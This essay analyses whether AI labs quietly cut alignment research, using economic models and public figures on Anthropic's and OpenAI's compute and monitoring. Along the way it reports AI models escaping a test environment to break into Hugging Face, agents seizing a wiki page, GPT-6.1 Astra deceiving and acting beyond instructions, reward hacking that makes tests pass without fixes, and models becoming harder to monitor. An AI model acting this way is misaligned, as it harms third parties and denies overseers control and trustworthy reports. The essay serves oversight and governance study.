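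Insurance works well for common injuries because insurers can adjust each company's premium to its record. With rare accidents, insurers face the same problem as investors. An insurer that covers 29 similar factories for ten years collects 290 factory-years of records, which is enough to distinguish an average risk of 1% from one of 2%. But it can't tell from those records which factories are dangerous. To charge each factory the right premium, the insurer would have to inspect it.

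Inspectors can find a worn valve before it fails. Rose suggests that closer FAA supervision may be one reason the largest airlines' safety did not depend on their profits, although these airlines may also have found it easier to raise money. In nuclear power, Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner trying to sell as much electricity as possible might have kept a damaged reactor running.

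Inspectors also need to be independent of the company. The FAA let some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether the company's planes met the rules. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced "undue influence". The House committee's staff found cases in which these employees knew of problems and did not tell the FAA.

Fear of an expensive accident gives a company another reason to spend on safety. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1% lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, though they couldn't rule out other explanations. But Boeing also had a great deal to lose. In January 2020 it put the cost of the crashes at $19 billion, which is at least two years of profit from the MAX at peak production if the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated the profit on each plane correctly. The prospect of such a loss doesn't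 protect a safety budget if managers think the accident won't happen.

It also gives little protection at a company with nothing left to lose. Cohn and Wardlaw cite research by Dionne and colleagues, who found some evidence that debt affected airline accidents, but only at airlines whose debts exceeded their assets. Hausman likewise warns that the results for nuclear plants may not hold at a plant about to close. Its owner has no future profits to protect and might skip repairs that would be worthwhile at a plant with years left to run.

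## What can outsiders learn about what AI labs spend on safety?

The most direct public figure comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026. Outsiders can't work out the company's annual safety spending from this. Other large labs appear to have published nothing as direct, so outsiders have to rely on company statements, former employees' accounts and published research.

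### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published the estimate in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how much AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own). Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called days earlier for leading labs to slow down together. Anthropic was therefore showing how outsiders might follow the pace of AI development, and the safety share was one of its measures.

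Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to July 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The total covers only research and development compute, so it excludes salaries and the chips that answer customers' requests. Anthropic warned that the share doesn't directly measure its effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, the Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For example, if a lab has 30 safety researchers who use 6 units of compute and 100 other researchers who use 94, safety work gets 6% of the compute but 23% of the researchers.

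A single week is also a poor sample because large training runs start and stop. If safety work uses 6 units every week and other research usually uses 94, safety's share is usually 6%. In a week when a big training run adds another 100 units, the share falls to 3%, even though safety work still uses 6 units. To interpret the July figure, we would need to know what else Anthropic was running that week. Anthropic also chose the week and made the estimate itself, though a company trying to look good would probably have chosen a higher figure than 6%.

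The share spent on safety also depends on what counts as safety work. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, but also to be honest and harmless. A lab could count all, part or none of that stage as safety work.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work makes AI more capable, so that governments or labs could limit the compute used for it. They found the boundaries too fuzzy for a perfect classification and preferred to count doubtful work as capabilities research. A lab that followed their rule would report a smaller safety share than one that counted doubtful work as safety, even if both had the same people doing the same experiments.

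The share of compute that a lab reports as safety work also depends on which total it uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a lab's compute report, in which 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 4% to other research, and 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the "other research" is safety work, safety makes up 4% of the lab's compute but 6% of its research compute. Adding the classifiers raises safety to 8% of all compute, or 11% of research and classifiers combined, and the lab could truthfully report any of these four figures.

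Anthropic also released some counts of its safety checks. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that a system that checks actions beforehand had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read the 50 or so with the highest priority. A few employees could presumably read that many, so most of the cost of this checking is probably compute. An accountant could reasonably classify that cost as safety, security or ordinary operations.

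### What company accounts reveal

To convert the 6% into dollars, we need Anthropic's total compute bill. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, took the figures from the company's prospectus, the document investors receive before a company first sells shares to the public. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent 48% of it on compute and infrastructure, or about $5.6 billion ($430 million a week).

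If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be about $26 million a week. The true figure is probably well below that, because much of the compute served customers. This method could also underestimate the figure if the July bill was well above the second quarter's average, which is possible at a company growing so fast. Only part of the money would have gone to alignment research.

There is no sign that Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), contains a separate safety budget, though it would be an obvious place to publish one. Mowshowitz went through the document with the dangers of AI in mind, and none of his ten main takeaways was a figure for safety spending. The closest was a complaint that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The 335 pages could still contain a figure that didn't make his list,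 but the company has evidently not drawn investors' attention to it.

Accounting rules don't require Anthropic, Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, or SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, to separate safety from their other research costs. Alphabet and Meta each report a total for research and development that covers far more than AI, and neither regularly gives a separate figure for AI safety. SpaceX also builds rockets and satellites, so its total research spending would be an even worse guide to xAI's safety work. Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX don't appear to have published an equivalent of Anthropic's 6%.

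In 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, announced that it had spent more than $13 billion on "safety and security" since 2016. But that money went largely to policing what people post on its social networks, so we can learn nothing from the figure about spending on alignment research.

### OpenAI's 2023 pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years.

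Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. A few days later, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The magazine cited about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated the pledge in August 2024 as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the company. This version is much easier to meet because a company-wide total can include product testing and monitoring, which OpenAI would have to do anyway to sell its products. It could meet the target while giving very little to the research that the superalignment team was set up to do.

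OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the figures that outsiders would need to check either version. The original wording also allowed the company to supply the compute evenly or keep most of it for the final year, which makes a check difficult before the four years end in July 2027. Because the promise covered only compute secured by July 2023, its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the company bought more chips. If a lab's compute grows tenfold, 20% of the original amount is 2% of the new total.

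This is probably the best-documented case of a lab giving alignment research less than it had promised. Outsiders know about it only because people left and talked. Outsiders still don't know how much compute the team received or why OpenAI refused the requests. Managers might have wanted the chips for products, doubted that the proposed experiments were worth running, or had too few chips for everyone.

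### OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that OpenAI introduced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work in August 2026. The system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, a figure unrelated to OpenAI's 20% pledge. OpenAI said it would not pass this cost on to customers.

Two events led to the change. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk, as defined in its safety framework.

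OpenAI's 20% can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 6%, because it is a percentage of only the compute that the monitoring system covers. Suppose OpenAI's research uses 100 units of compute before any monitoring. If the system covers 10 of those units, it adds 2, or about 2% of the new total. If it covers all 100, it adds 20, or about 17%. Monitoring would make up 6% of the total if the system covered about 32 units. OpenAI's figure also describes one safeguard, while Anthropic's describes safety work in general. A lab could use a lot of compute for monitoring and hardly any for alignment research, or the reverse.

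Safety delays may have cost OpenAI more that month than the monitoring did. Constantin also reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it strengthened its research systems, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. A lab can lose sales through delays like these, and perhaps its lead over a rival, but even an honest safety budget would leave those losses out.

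### Counting papers, people and policies

Outsiders can also estimate a lab's priorities from what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that the safety share of Anthropic's research output had fallen steadily. The author was surprised, and suggested that the real share might not have changed, because teams working on capabilities, such as the one behind the programming tool Claude Code, might have begun to publish more.

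On the other hand, publications probably overstate safety's share of a lab's research, because labs have good reason to keep capabilities research secret from competitors and usually less reason to hide safety research. A constant bias of this kind would distort the level but not create a downward trend. The trend is misleading only if labs have changed what they are willing to publish, as the author suspected of Anthropic. Counting papers also gives a short theoretical note the same weight as a year of costly experiments.

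Staff counts avoid some of these problems, but they often depend on one person's memory. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can) had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Someone with a broader idea of safety work would have counted more people both times. A head count also wouldn't show the problem Leike described, because a team can keep all its researchers and still lack the chips to run their experiments.

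Safety scorecards collect information on a wider range of topics. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sends companies a survey for its scorecard. In the section on whistleblowing, a company can reply "Prefer not to answer" or say that it has a policy but keeps it private. In its answers, Anthropic referred the institute to its public website for some details and said it expected to share more soon.

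A scorecard like this helps show which policies a company has adopted, but it is a poor guide to spending because a good whistleblowing policy costs much less than a large alignment experiment. A lab could raise its score by writing better documents while moving chips away from safety research.

### What evaluators and boards can see

Some outsiders have seen much more than the public has. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

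An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on five passages missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Both reviews examined the effects of automating AI research and neither audited safety spending, but they suggest that Anthropic will show selected outsiders information it won't publish.

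Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organizations inside the company. The evaluators would have about as much access as its own risk assessment teams and would monitor measures such as the allocation of compute. If they were free to report their findings, the public would no longer have to rely on the company's own estimate of the safety share.

According to Wheatley, Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That seems right for the amount of compute a job uses, but the job's purpose is harder to verify, especially if the same experiment could make a model both safer and more useful. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to regularly publish breakdowns of what their compute is used for and have outside auditors check them.

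Labs do sometimes follow each other's example. Kaplan writes that in November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Anthropic published its own in December. Labs had rarely shared this kind of data before. But pretraining loss tracks how capable models are becoming, and no other lab appears to have published its own safety share in response to Anthropic's 6%.

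Company directors should be able to see internal budgets if they ask. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Those directors may be better placed than anyone else outside management to notice a cut in alignment research. Outsiders also can't easily find out whether those directors regularly ask for the figures.

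| Who can see it | Information | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure | How much went to safety |
| The public | Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of research compute in one week | The share in other weeks, and whether an outsider would classify the work the same way |
| The public | The 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring | How much work the system covers |
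| The public | Published research and companies' answers to scorecard surveys | What labs leave unpublished, and how much any of it cost |
| Evaluators | Evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment | Safety budgets, which METR was not assessing |
| Boards, if they ask | Internal budgets, staffing and use of compute | Whether directors ask, and what managers tell them |
| Current and former staff | Roughly how much compute OpenAI's superalignment team received | The exact amount, and why it was not more |
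| Nobody outside the lab | Which safety projects managers turned down or stopped | Whether those projects were worth doing |
| Nobody outside the lab | Whether researchers counted under safety spend their time on products | How much of a reported safety budget pays for safety |

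## Is alignment research especially exposed to hidden cuts?

Some alignment research is especially exposed to hidden cuts, but much of what labs call safety work isn't. In Stein's model, managers cut spending when outsiders can't see its level, when the cut improves a figure that investors watch, and when it doesn't hurt the company until after the managers have sold some of their shares. Research on risks from future AI systems fits this description fairly well. Training that makes a model follow instructions doesn't, because customers would soon notice if a lab did less of it.

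### How well the model's assumptions fit

Investors can't see how much a lab spends on alignment research, but its staff can see a good deal. Anthropic publishes its safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. It withholds some passages to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to every full-time employee, the board and the trust that elects most of the directors. A cut therefore stays hidden only while employees keep quiet. About ten months after OpenAI made its pledge, the press reported that its superalignment team had gone short of chips.

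A lab that moves chips and researchers from alignment to its next model may get a higher benchmark score, an earlier release or faster revenue growth, even if its profit doesn't rise. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep producing better models to justify valuations in the trillions of dollars. Model quality seems to affect sales quickly. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users' dislike of several of its Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

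Moving chips away from safety work might not gain a lab much, though. If safety work uses 6 of every 100 units of research compute, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July, halving that share gives the other researchers 97 units instead of 94, about 3% more.

A manager in a hurry might gain more by shortening a safety test than by trimming the research budget. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, or about 2.9% a week. If that growth had come two weeks later, the quarter's revenue would have been about $0.9 billion lower, and investors would have seen growth of 37%. Six percent of Anthropic's whole compute bill for a quarter, at the spring rate, is about $340 million. The comparison is rough, because much of the growth would have come without any new model. Outsiders see when a model comes out but can't tell how long the lab had meant to test it.

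How soon a cut to alignment research causes harm depends on what the research would have prevented. Some failures appear within weeks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some staff use a model trained for long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and added monitoring, then restored access for a limited group.

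Research on dangers that only a much more capable system would pose takes longer to pay off, but perhaps not much longer. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. A manager who believes that, and will still own most of their shares by then, has a selfish reason to fund the research now, unlike one who expects such systems in ten years and can sell next year. So the faster managers expect AI to advance, the less short-termism should affect this research, at least if they also believe it works.

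### Safety work that outsiders can and can't see

Most of the training that makes models follow instructions is part of the product, so labs have good commercial reasons to train away the failures that customers notice. They have weaker commercial reasons to look for failures where customers can't check the result. One example is reward hacking, a model's habit of earning a high score in training without doing what its developers intended. A model with this habit might make a program pass its tests without fixing the fault, and a customer who sees the tests pass may be satisfied for months.

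Papers, test results and the reports that labs publish with new models are visible, but most readers would find it hard to judge their quality. According to the theory of visible investment, a lab that wants to impress outsiders may do too much of this work. The evidence that labs do so is weak. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to classify research by its title. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic came from items featured on the companies' websites, and a company might well feature its safety work more often than its other research. The figures for Google DeepMind came from an index of papers, which the author considered a better guide to how researchers spend their time. If labs were shifting toward visible safety work, we would expect its share of their output to rise, but at Anthropic it has fallen.

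Internal monitoring is much harder to see from outside. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that before the Hugging Face break-in it concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its largest training runs and its internal use of advanced models, and didn't monitor every run in which a model used tools. Afterwards it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a certain level of ability. By November, monitoring covered all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

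We would expect this if OpenAI had underfunded monitoring until an accident exposed the gap, but also if it had honestly misjudged which runs were dangerous. The expansion adds about a fifth to the inference compute it covers (inference means running a model rather than training it). Even a patient owner might have hesitated to spend that much before seeing what the models could do.

Anthropic's roadmap gives a rare view of how a lab ranks hidden projects. In April 2026, the company started two long-range "moonshot" security projects, one to test whether important work could run on isolated networks and one to verify that a model's answers came from a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from May 15 to September 30 and moved the resources to a broad set of nearer-term security improvements. In October, it reported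 that it had broadly achieved both aims, though it had skipped matching physical security "in favor of other work".

Anthropic shifted from long-range work to nearer-term work, as Stein would predict. But the nearer-term work was also for safety, and Anthropic explained that it expected greater safety benefits from it. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. A manager trying to impress investors would have been unlikely to assign the extra staff to internal security.

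The same roadmap contains a more ambiguous case. Until October, one of Anthropic's goals was to keep its models in line with its constitution, a document that describes how they should behave. For this goal, it checked a sample of its training data and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It stopped doing the check routinely, and a later rerun found nothing either. Anthropic also deliberately built flawed models to test its arguments that its models were aligned, but it did less of this testing than it had intended. It then retired the goal while it considered which goals would work best for alignment.

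Dropping a check that finds nothing is often sensible. A clean result is more reassuring when the sample is larger. If a lab inspects 300 random items and finds no problems, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% are bad. If it has millions of items, thousands could still be bad. Managers can easily defend dropping such a check whether their motives are good or bad.

Anthropic describes its public goals as a "forcing function" that helps departments coordinate. If that works, we would expect staff to favor goals with deadlines, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor favors the hours that earn a bonus. After the October changes, security, safeguards against misuse, and policy all had dated goals, and alignment had none of its own. (A plan to monitor all critical AI development inside the company by January 2027 should catch some misaligned behavior too.)

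### What customers and employees reward

Safety can attract customers. Anthropic suggests in its prospectus that its focus on safety may appeal to businesses, which have reason to want a supplier that won't embarrass them. Consumers may care as well. A standoff with the Pentagon helped cause a spike in use that briefly put Anthropic's Claude app at the top of the US App Store, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026). The dispute pleased critics of President Trump as well as advocates of AI safety, so we can't tell how many new users came because of safety.

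Those users were reacting to something in the news. They didn't know how many chips Anthropic gave its alignment researchers, so they could not have reacted to that. A business can likewise try a model, read the published test results and ask about security certificates, but it will struggle to find out whether the lab has stopped a project on risks from models two generations away. Wanting a reputation for safety therefore gives a lab a reason to do the work that buyers can see. It protects hidden work only if managers think that neglecting that work would lead to an accident, or a leak, while they still have something to lose.

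Customers may also dislike a safety measure they can see. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model. In May 2026, Anthropic said it was changing its data retention for certain future models for safety reasons. If Fable was one of those models, Anthropic may have lost business because of this precaution.

Employees are better placed than customers to reward hidden work. Anthropic exists partly because a group of OpenAI researchers wanted more attention to alignment. Contrary Research quotes Dario Amodei as saying that the founders believed making models bigger would keep improving them but would not by itself give them good values. A lab that neglects alignment could lose such people to a rival, and most investors would notice if a leading research team left.

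The threat of resignation is probably the best reason to doubt that hidden cuts go very deep, but it works only before people leave. When the employees who care most about safety resign, those who remain may be less likely to object to the next cut. OpenAI lost the leaders of its superalignment team in 2024 and went on to release a series of leading models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same year over safety concerns, told Mills that he had since been invited to speak to current AI company employees, and that the companies were continually debating whether they should stop. Employees with such doubts can put pressure on managers from inside, though many also own shares that would become more valuable after a successful release.

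### When accidents become expensive

Labs now suffer the consequences of some accidents quickly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly soon, but a significant amount involving Astra was still on hold in mid-August, and the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Consequences that arrive within four months could deter even a manager who plans to sell next year.

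When OpenAI moved its research to more secure systems, it also gave safety and alignment work priority. A company that wanted to quietly deprive that work of resources could have put it last.

An accident has this effect only if people hear about it. Fortune (2026) reported in September that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had not disclosed the incident. If managers expect to keep some accidents quiet, the fear of bad publicity will protect less of the budget.

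Accidents are also a poor guide to research on dangers that haven't occurred yet. After a break-in, it is easier to argue for stronger barriers and more monitoring than for work on a kind of deception that no current model can manage. The July accident probably helped OpenAI's alignment researchers too, since the company began to require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training. But a lab could respond to every accident it has and still do too little to prevent a much worse one.

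### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

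This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the short-termism story, in which a lab under commercial pressure releases whatever it has. OpenAI gave up sales from a more capable model that was nearly ready. Someone had also funded the tests that the model failed, and managers had listened to the people who ran them.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI sacrificed. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it lost only the extra sales that a better version would have brought until another successor was ready. It may also have avoided a commercial failure, because customers want an agent that persists through obstacles but not one that lies to them or opens applications without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, similarly writes that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized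 behavior.

The decision was also public. OpenAI announced it a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when the industry was under pressure to show that it could control its models. The decision may have been sincere, but it was also a very clear way to show that the company took safety seriously. Models of hidden cuts are consistent with labs making sacrifices that everyone can see, so the decision is weak evidence about what happens to research whose loss outsiders wouldn't notice.

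OpenAI's two-week pause in August was public too. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company had publicly committed to pause development if a model reached a "critical" level of risk, Fortune (2026) reported. Breaking that promise would have been embarrassing. But labs can also withdraw such promises openly. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to stop training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

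How much a lab loses by pausing depends on what its rivals do. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone either. Even managers who don't care about today's share price might refuse to pause because they fear losing ground, so refusing isn't necessarily short-termist.

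### Do safety scores measure safety?

If labs favor work that outsiders can see, it matters whether the visible results reflect safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on many AI safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability and training compute. The title refers to the risk that labs will present ordinary capability improvements as safety progress.

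Suppose one more unit of compute raises a model's safety score by three points if the lab spends it on general training, and by one point if it goes to alignment research. A lab that moves a unit from alignment research to general training then gains two points, so it could truthfully report a better safety score after cutting its alignment research. In the multitask model, managers neglect work that nobody measures, but here they would neglect alignment research even though outsiders were trying to measure safety.

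Safety scores may still be useful despite their close correlation with capability scores. Newer models tend to have had more training of every kind, including safety training, so both sets of scores could rise together even if safety work caused much of the improvement in safety. Greater ability may also make a model safer, since a model that understands a request better will make fewer dangerous mistakes. The correlation is most a problem for anyone who wants to use safety scores to tell whether a lab has kept up its alignment research.

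Evidence since then is mixed. The failures that OpenAI found in July 2026 had escaped its existing pre-deployment tests, so good results before then would have been falsely reassuring. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed OpenAI's alignment tests even though it was apparently more capable than the model before it, so those tests can't have been measuring only capability. Labs can evidently build tests that separate alignment from capability, at least for some kinds of bad behavior. They also choose whether to publish those tests or the ones on which a stronger model automatically looks safer.

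A measure that tends to get worse as models improve would be harder to exploit. Mills reports that recent models reveal less about how they reach their answers, so how well people can monitor a model may be such a measure. In November, OpenAI proposed that the first shared safety check between labs should concern how well models can be monitored, but it did not specify the threshold or how a lab would pass.

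### Which work the model predicts labs will cut

The table's predictions are based on the assumption that managers care enough about today's valuation to act on it. They cover only where a lab would cut first, because the model can't be used to estimate how large the cuts would be.

| Work | Who would notice a cut | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Training models to follow instructions | Customers, within weeks | Little or no cut, except for failures that customers can't detect |
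| Papers, published tests and model reports | Readers, by the next release | No cut, and possibly too much effort |
| Time for testing before a release | Staff, and outsiders only if something goes wrong | Less time when a rival is ahead |
| Internal monitoring and security | Staff, and outsiders after an accident or leak | Cuts in quiet periods and more spending after accidents |
| Research on risks from future systems | The researchers themselves, and perhaps nobody else for years | The deepest cuts |

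Long-range capabilities research is also hard to see, but a lab can present it to investors as a source of future growth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who believe this will tolerate heavy spending on the plan, even if they can't judge individual projects.

Research on how a much more capable system might deceive its developers has no equally simple link to future revenue. If the research succeeds, the lab may be able to release that system safely, which could be worth a great deal. But investors would probably credit the revenue to the system, and rivals could use any methods the lab published. Research on future risks therefore seems more exposed to cuts than other long-range work at the same lab, partly because it is hidden and partly because the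 lab would keep less of the benefit.

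## Do the models fit labs funded by venture rounds, and what changes when they list?

Stein wrote about companies whose shares trade every day. A privately funded lab has no daily share price, so its managers can have a bad month without the share price falling. But they have to sell shares to investors from time to time, at a price that depends on how the lab seems to be doing. We would expect them to feel pressure mostly in the months before they raise money, whereas managers of a listed lab feel it every quarter.

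### Why private labs might escape the pressure

Investors in a private lab may hold board seats and see internal figures, so they may notice a cut in safety spending that the public can't see. Stein suggests that well-informed investors might be one reason Japanese managers in the 1980s worried less about share prices. A bank in the same industrial group as the company already knew the business, so managers had less need to impress anyone with a high share price.

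However, an investor who notices a cut may not mind it. A lab that neglects alignment research to look better before its next round needs to impress new investors, who know less than existing ones. A high share price in that round benefits everyone who already owns shares, including those on the board.

A stronger reason to expect less pressure is that a start-up's current results are a poor guide to its future. Jensen had argued that the stock market doesn't discourage long-term investment, citing companies like the biotechnology firm Genentech that had high share prices while they invested heavily and lost money. Stein replied that a start-up's eventual earnings may depend on a product that doesn't exist yet, so investors learn little from this year's loss. A money manager told him the joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive."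 When investors learn so little from a loss, the news weight, α₀, is small, and a manager gains little by making the loss smaller.

Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. If the joke is right, its managers have only recently had much reason to worry about earnings.

### Selling shares in rounds

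In Stein's model, the price weight, π, can represent the need to issue new shares. Managers who know they will have to issue shares later have a reason to inflate results now.

Suppose a lab worth $100 billion wants to raise $10 billion. If new investors value it correctly, they get 9.1% of the enlarged company. But if the managers move chips from alignment research to the next model, and a better benchmark score persuades investors that the lab is worth $110 billion, they will accept 8.3%. The existing owners gain as long as the move costs the lab less than about $0.9 billion in the long run. Investors who expect this will offer less, even to a lab that hasn't moved any chips.

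The pressure is weaker when a round sells only a small part of the lab. By December 2026, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion, or about 1.6% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). With a π of 0.016 and everything else as in Stein's worked example, the hurdle rate would be about 23%, compared with 10% for a patient owner and 52% in the original example.

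Stein's model leaves out the possibility that a funding round fails. In September, OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered both figures after investors showed less interest than it expected. A small start-up in that position might have had to close.

*Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) examines how founders respond to that danger. Under staged financing, investors fund a young firm in successive rounds, each depending on progress since the last, so they can abandon a disappointing project. The founder can make this less likely by dressing up short-term results. Cornelli and Yosha concluded in an earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), that founders will always do so if the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

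Their remedy is a convertible security, such as a loan that the investor can exchange for a fixed share of the company. Suppose an investor lends $10 million to a company that is really worth $40 million, and can convert the loan into half of the company. The founder keeps $30 million if the investor takes repayment, but only $20 million if the investor converts. Flattering results make the investor more likely to convert, so this founder risks losing $10 million by producing them.

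The terms have to be right, though. If the company were worth only $12 million, the founder would keep $2 million after repaying the loan but $6 million if the investor mistakenly converted it, so these terms wouldn't deter that founder. Cornelli and Yosha claim the benefit only for an "appropriately designed" security.

Anthropic has raised money through convertible notes, but the notes probably did little to restrain it by the time it listed. Mowshowitz considers them already converted in practice, because the company's value had risen so much. Better results can't make investors more likely to convert when they are already sure to. Investors also weren't going to abandon a lab with $131 billion on hand. Cornelli and Yosha's model fits a small AI start-up that needs another round within a year much better than the largest labs.

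### Revenue growth as the headline metric

Stein's argument about start-ups concerns earnings, but investors in a lab without profits can watch its revenue or its models' rankings instead. The news weight on each figure depends on how long changes in that figure tend to last. A business that has built an AI model into its software probably won't remove it next month, so much of any rise in revenue should last. If the variance of the lasting changes were four times the variance of the noise, α₀ would be 0.83, whether or not the lab made a profit.

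Investors may react even more strongly if they expect the growth rate to continue. Revenue that grows by 45% a quarter will be 4.4 times as large after a year, compared with 3.5 times at 37%. A two-week delay could have lowered Anthropic's reported growth in the third quarter of 2026 by the same eight percentage points. An investor who projected the lower rate forward would have cut their revenue forecast for a year later by 20%.

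Real investors were more careful. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, from $4.7 billion in the first, then grew by 45% in the third. People had partly anticipated this sharp slowdown, and the company's expected value fell by only about 4% on the news.

Williams considers the cause of the slowdown the biggest open question about Anthropic's finances. Growth might pick up again, or demand for Claude Code and its other products might be close to its limit. Mowshowitz expected a recovery in the fourth quarter and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the third. Investors in Stein's model also can't tell a lasting change from noise. While they are this unsure, one more strong quarter could raise the share price a lot.

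Model rankings should have a lower news weight than revenue because a lead in them is less likely to last. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, written when Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and xAI, warned that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. The exception is when investors use rankings to guess the next quarter's sales.

### What happens to investment after a listing

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed US companies with similar private ones, using more than 400,000 company-years of data on private companies from 2001 to 2011. The private companies invested substantially more, even though listed companies can raise money more cheaply. Their investment also responded about four times as strongly to changes in investment opportunities.

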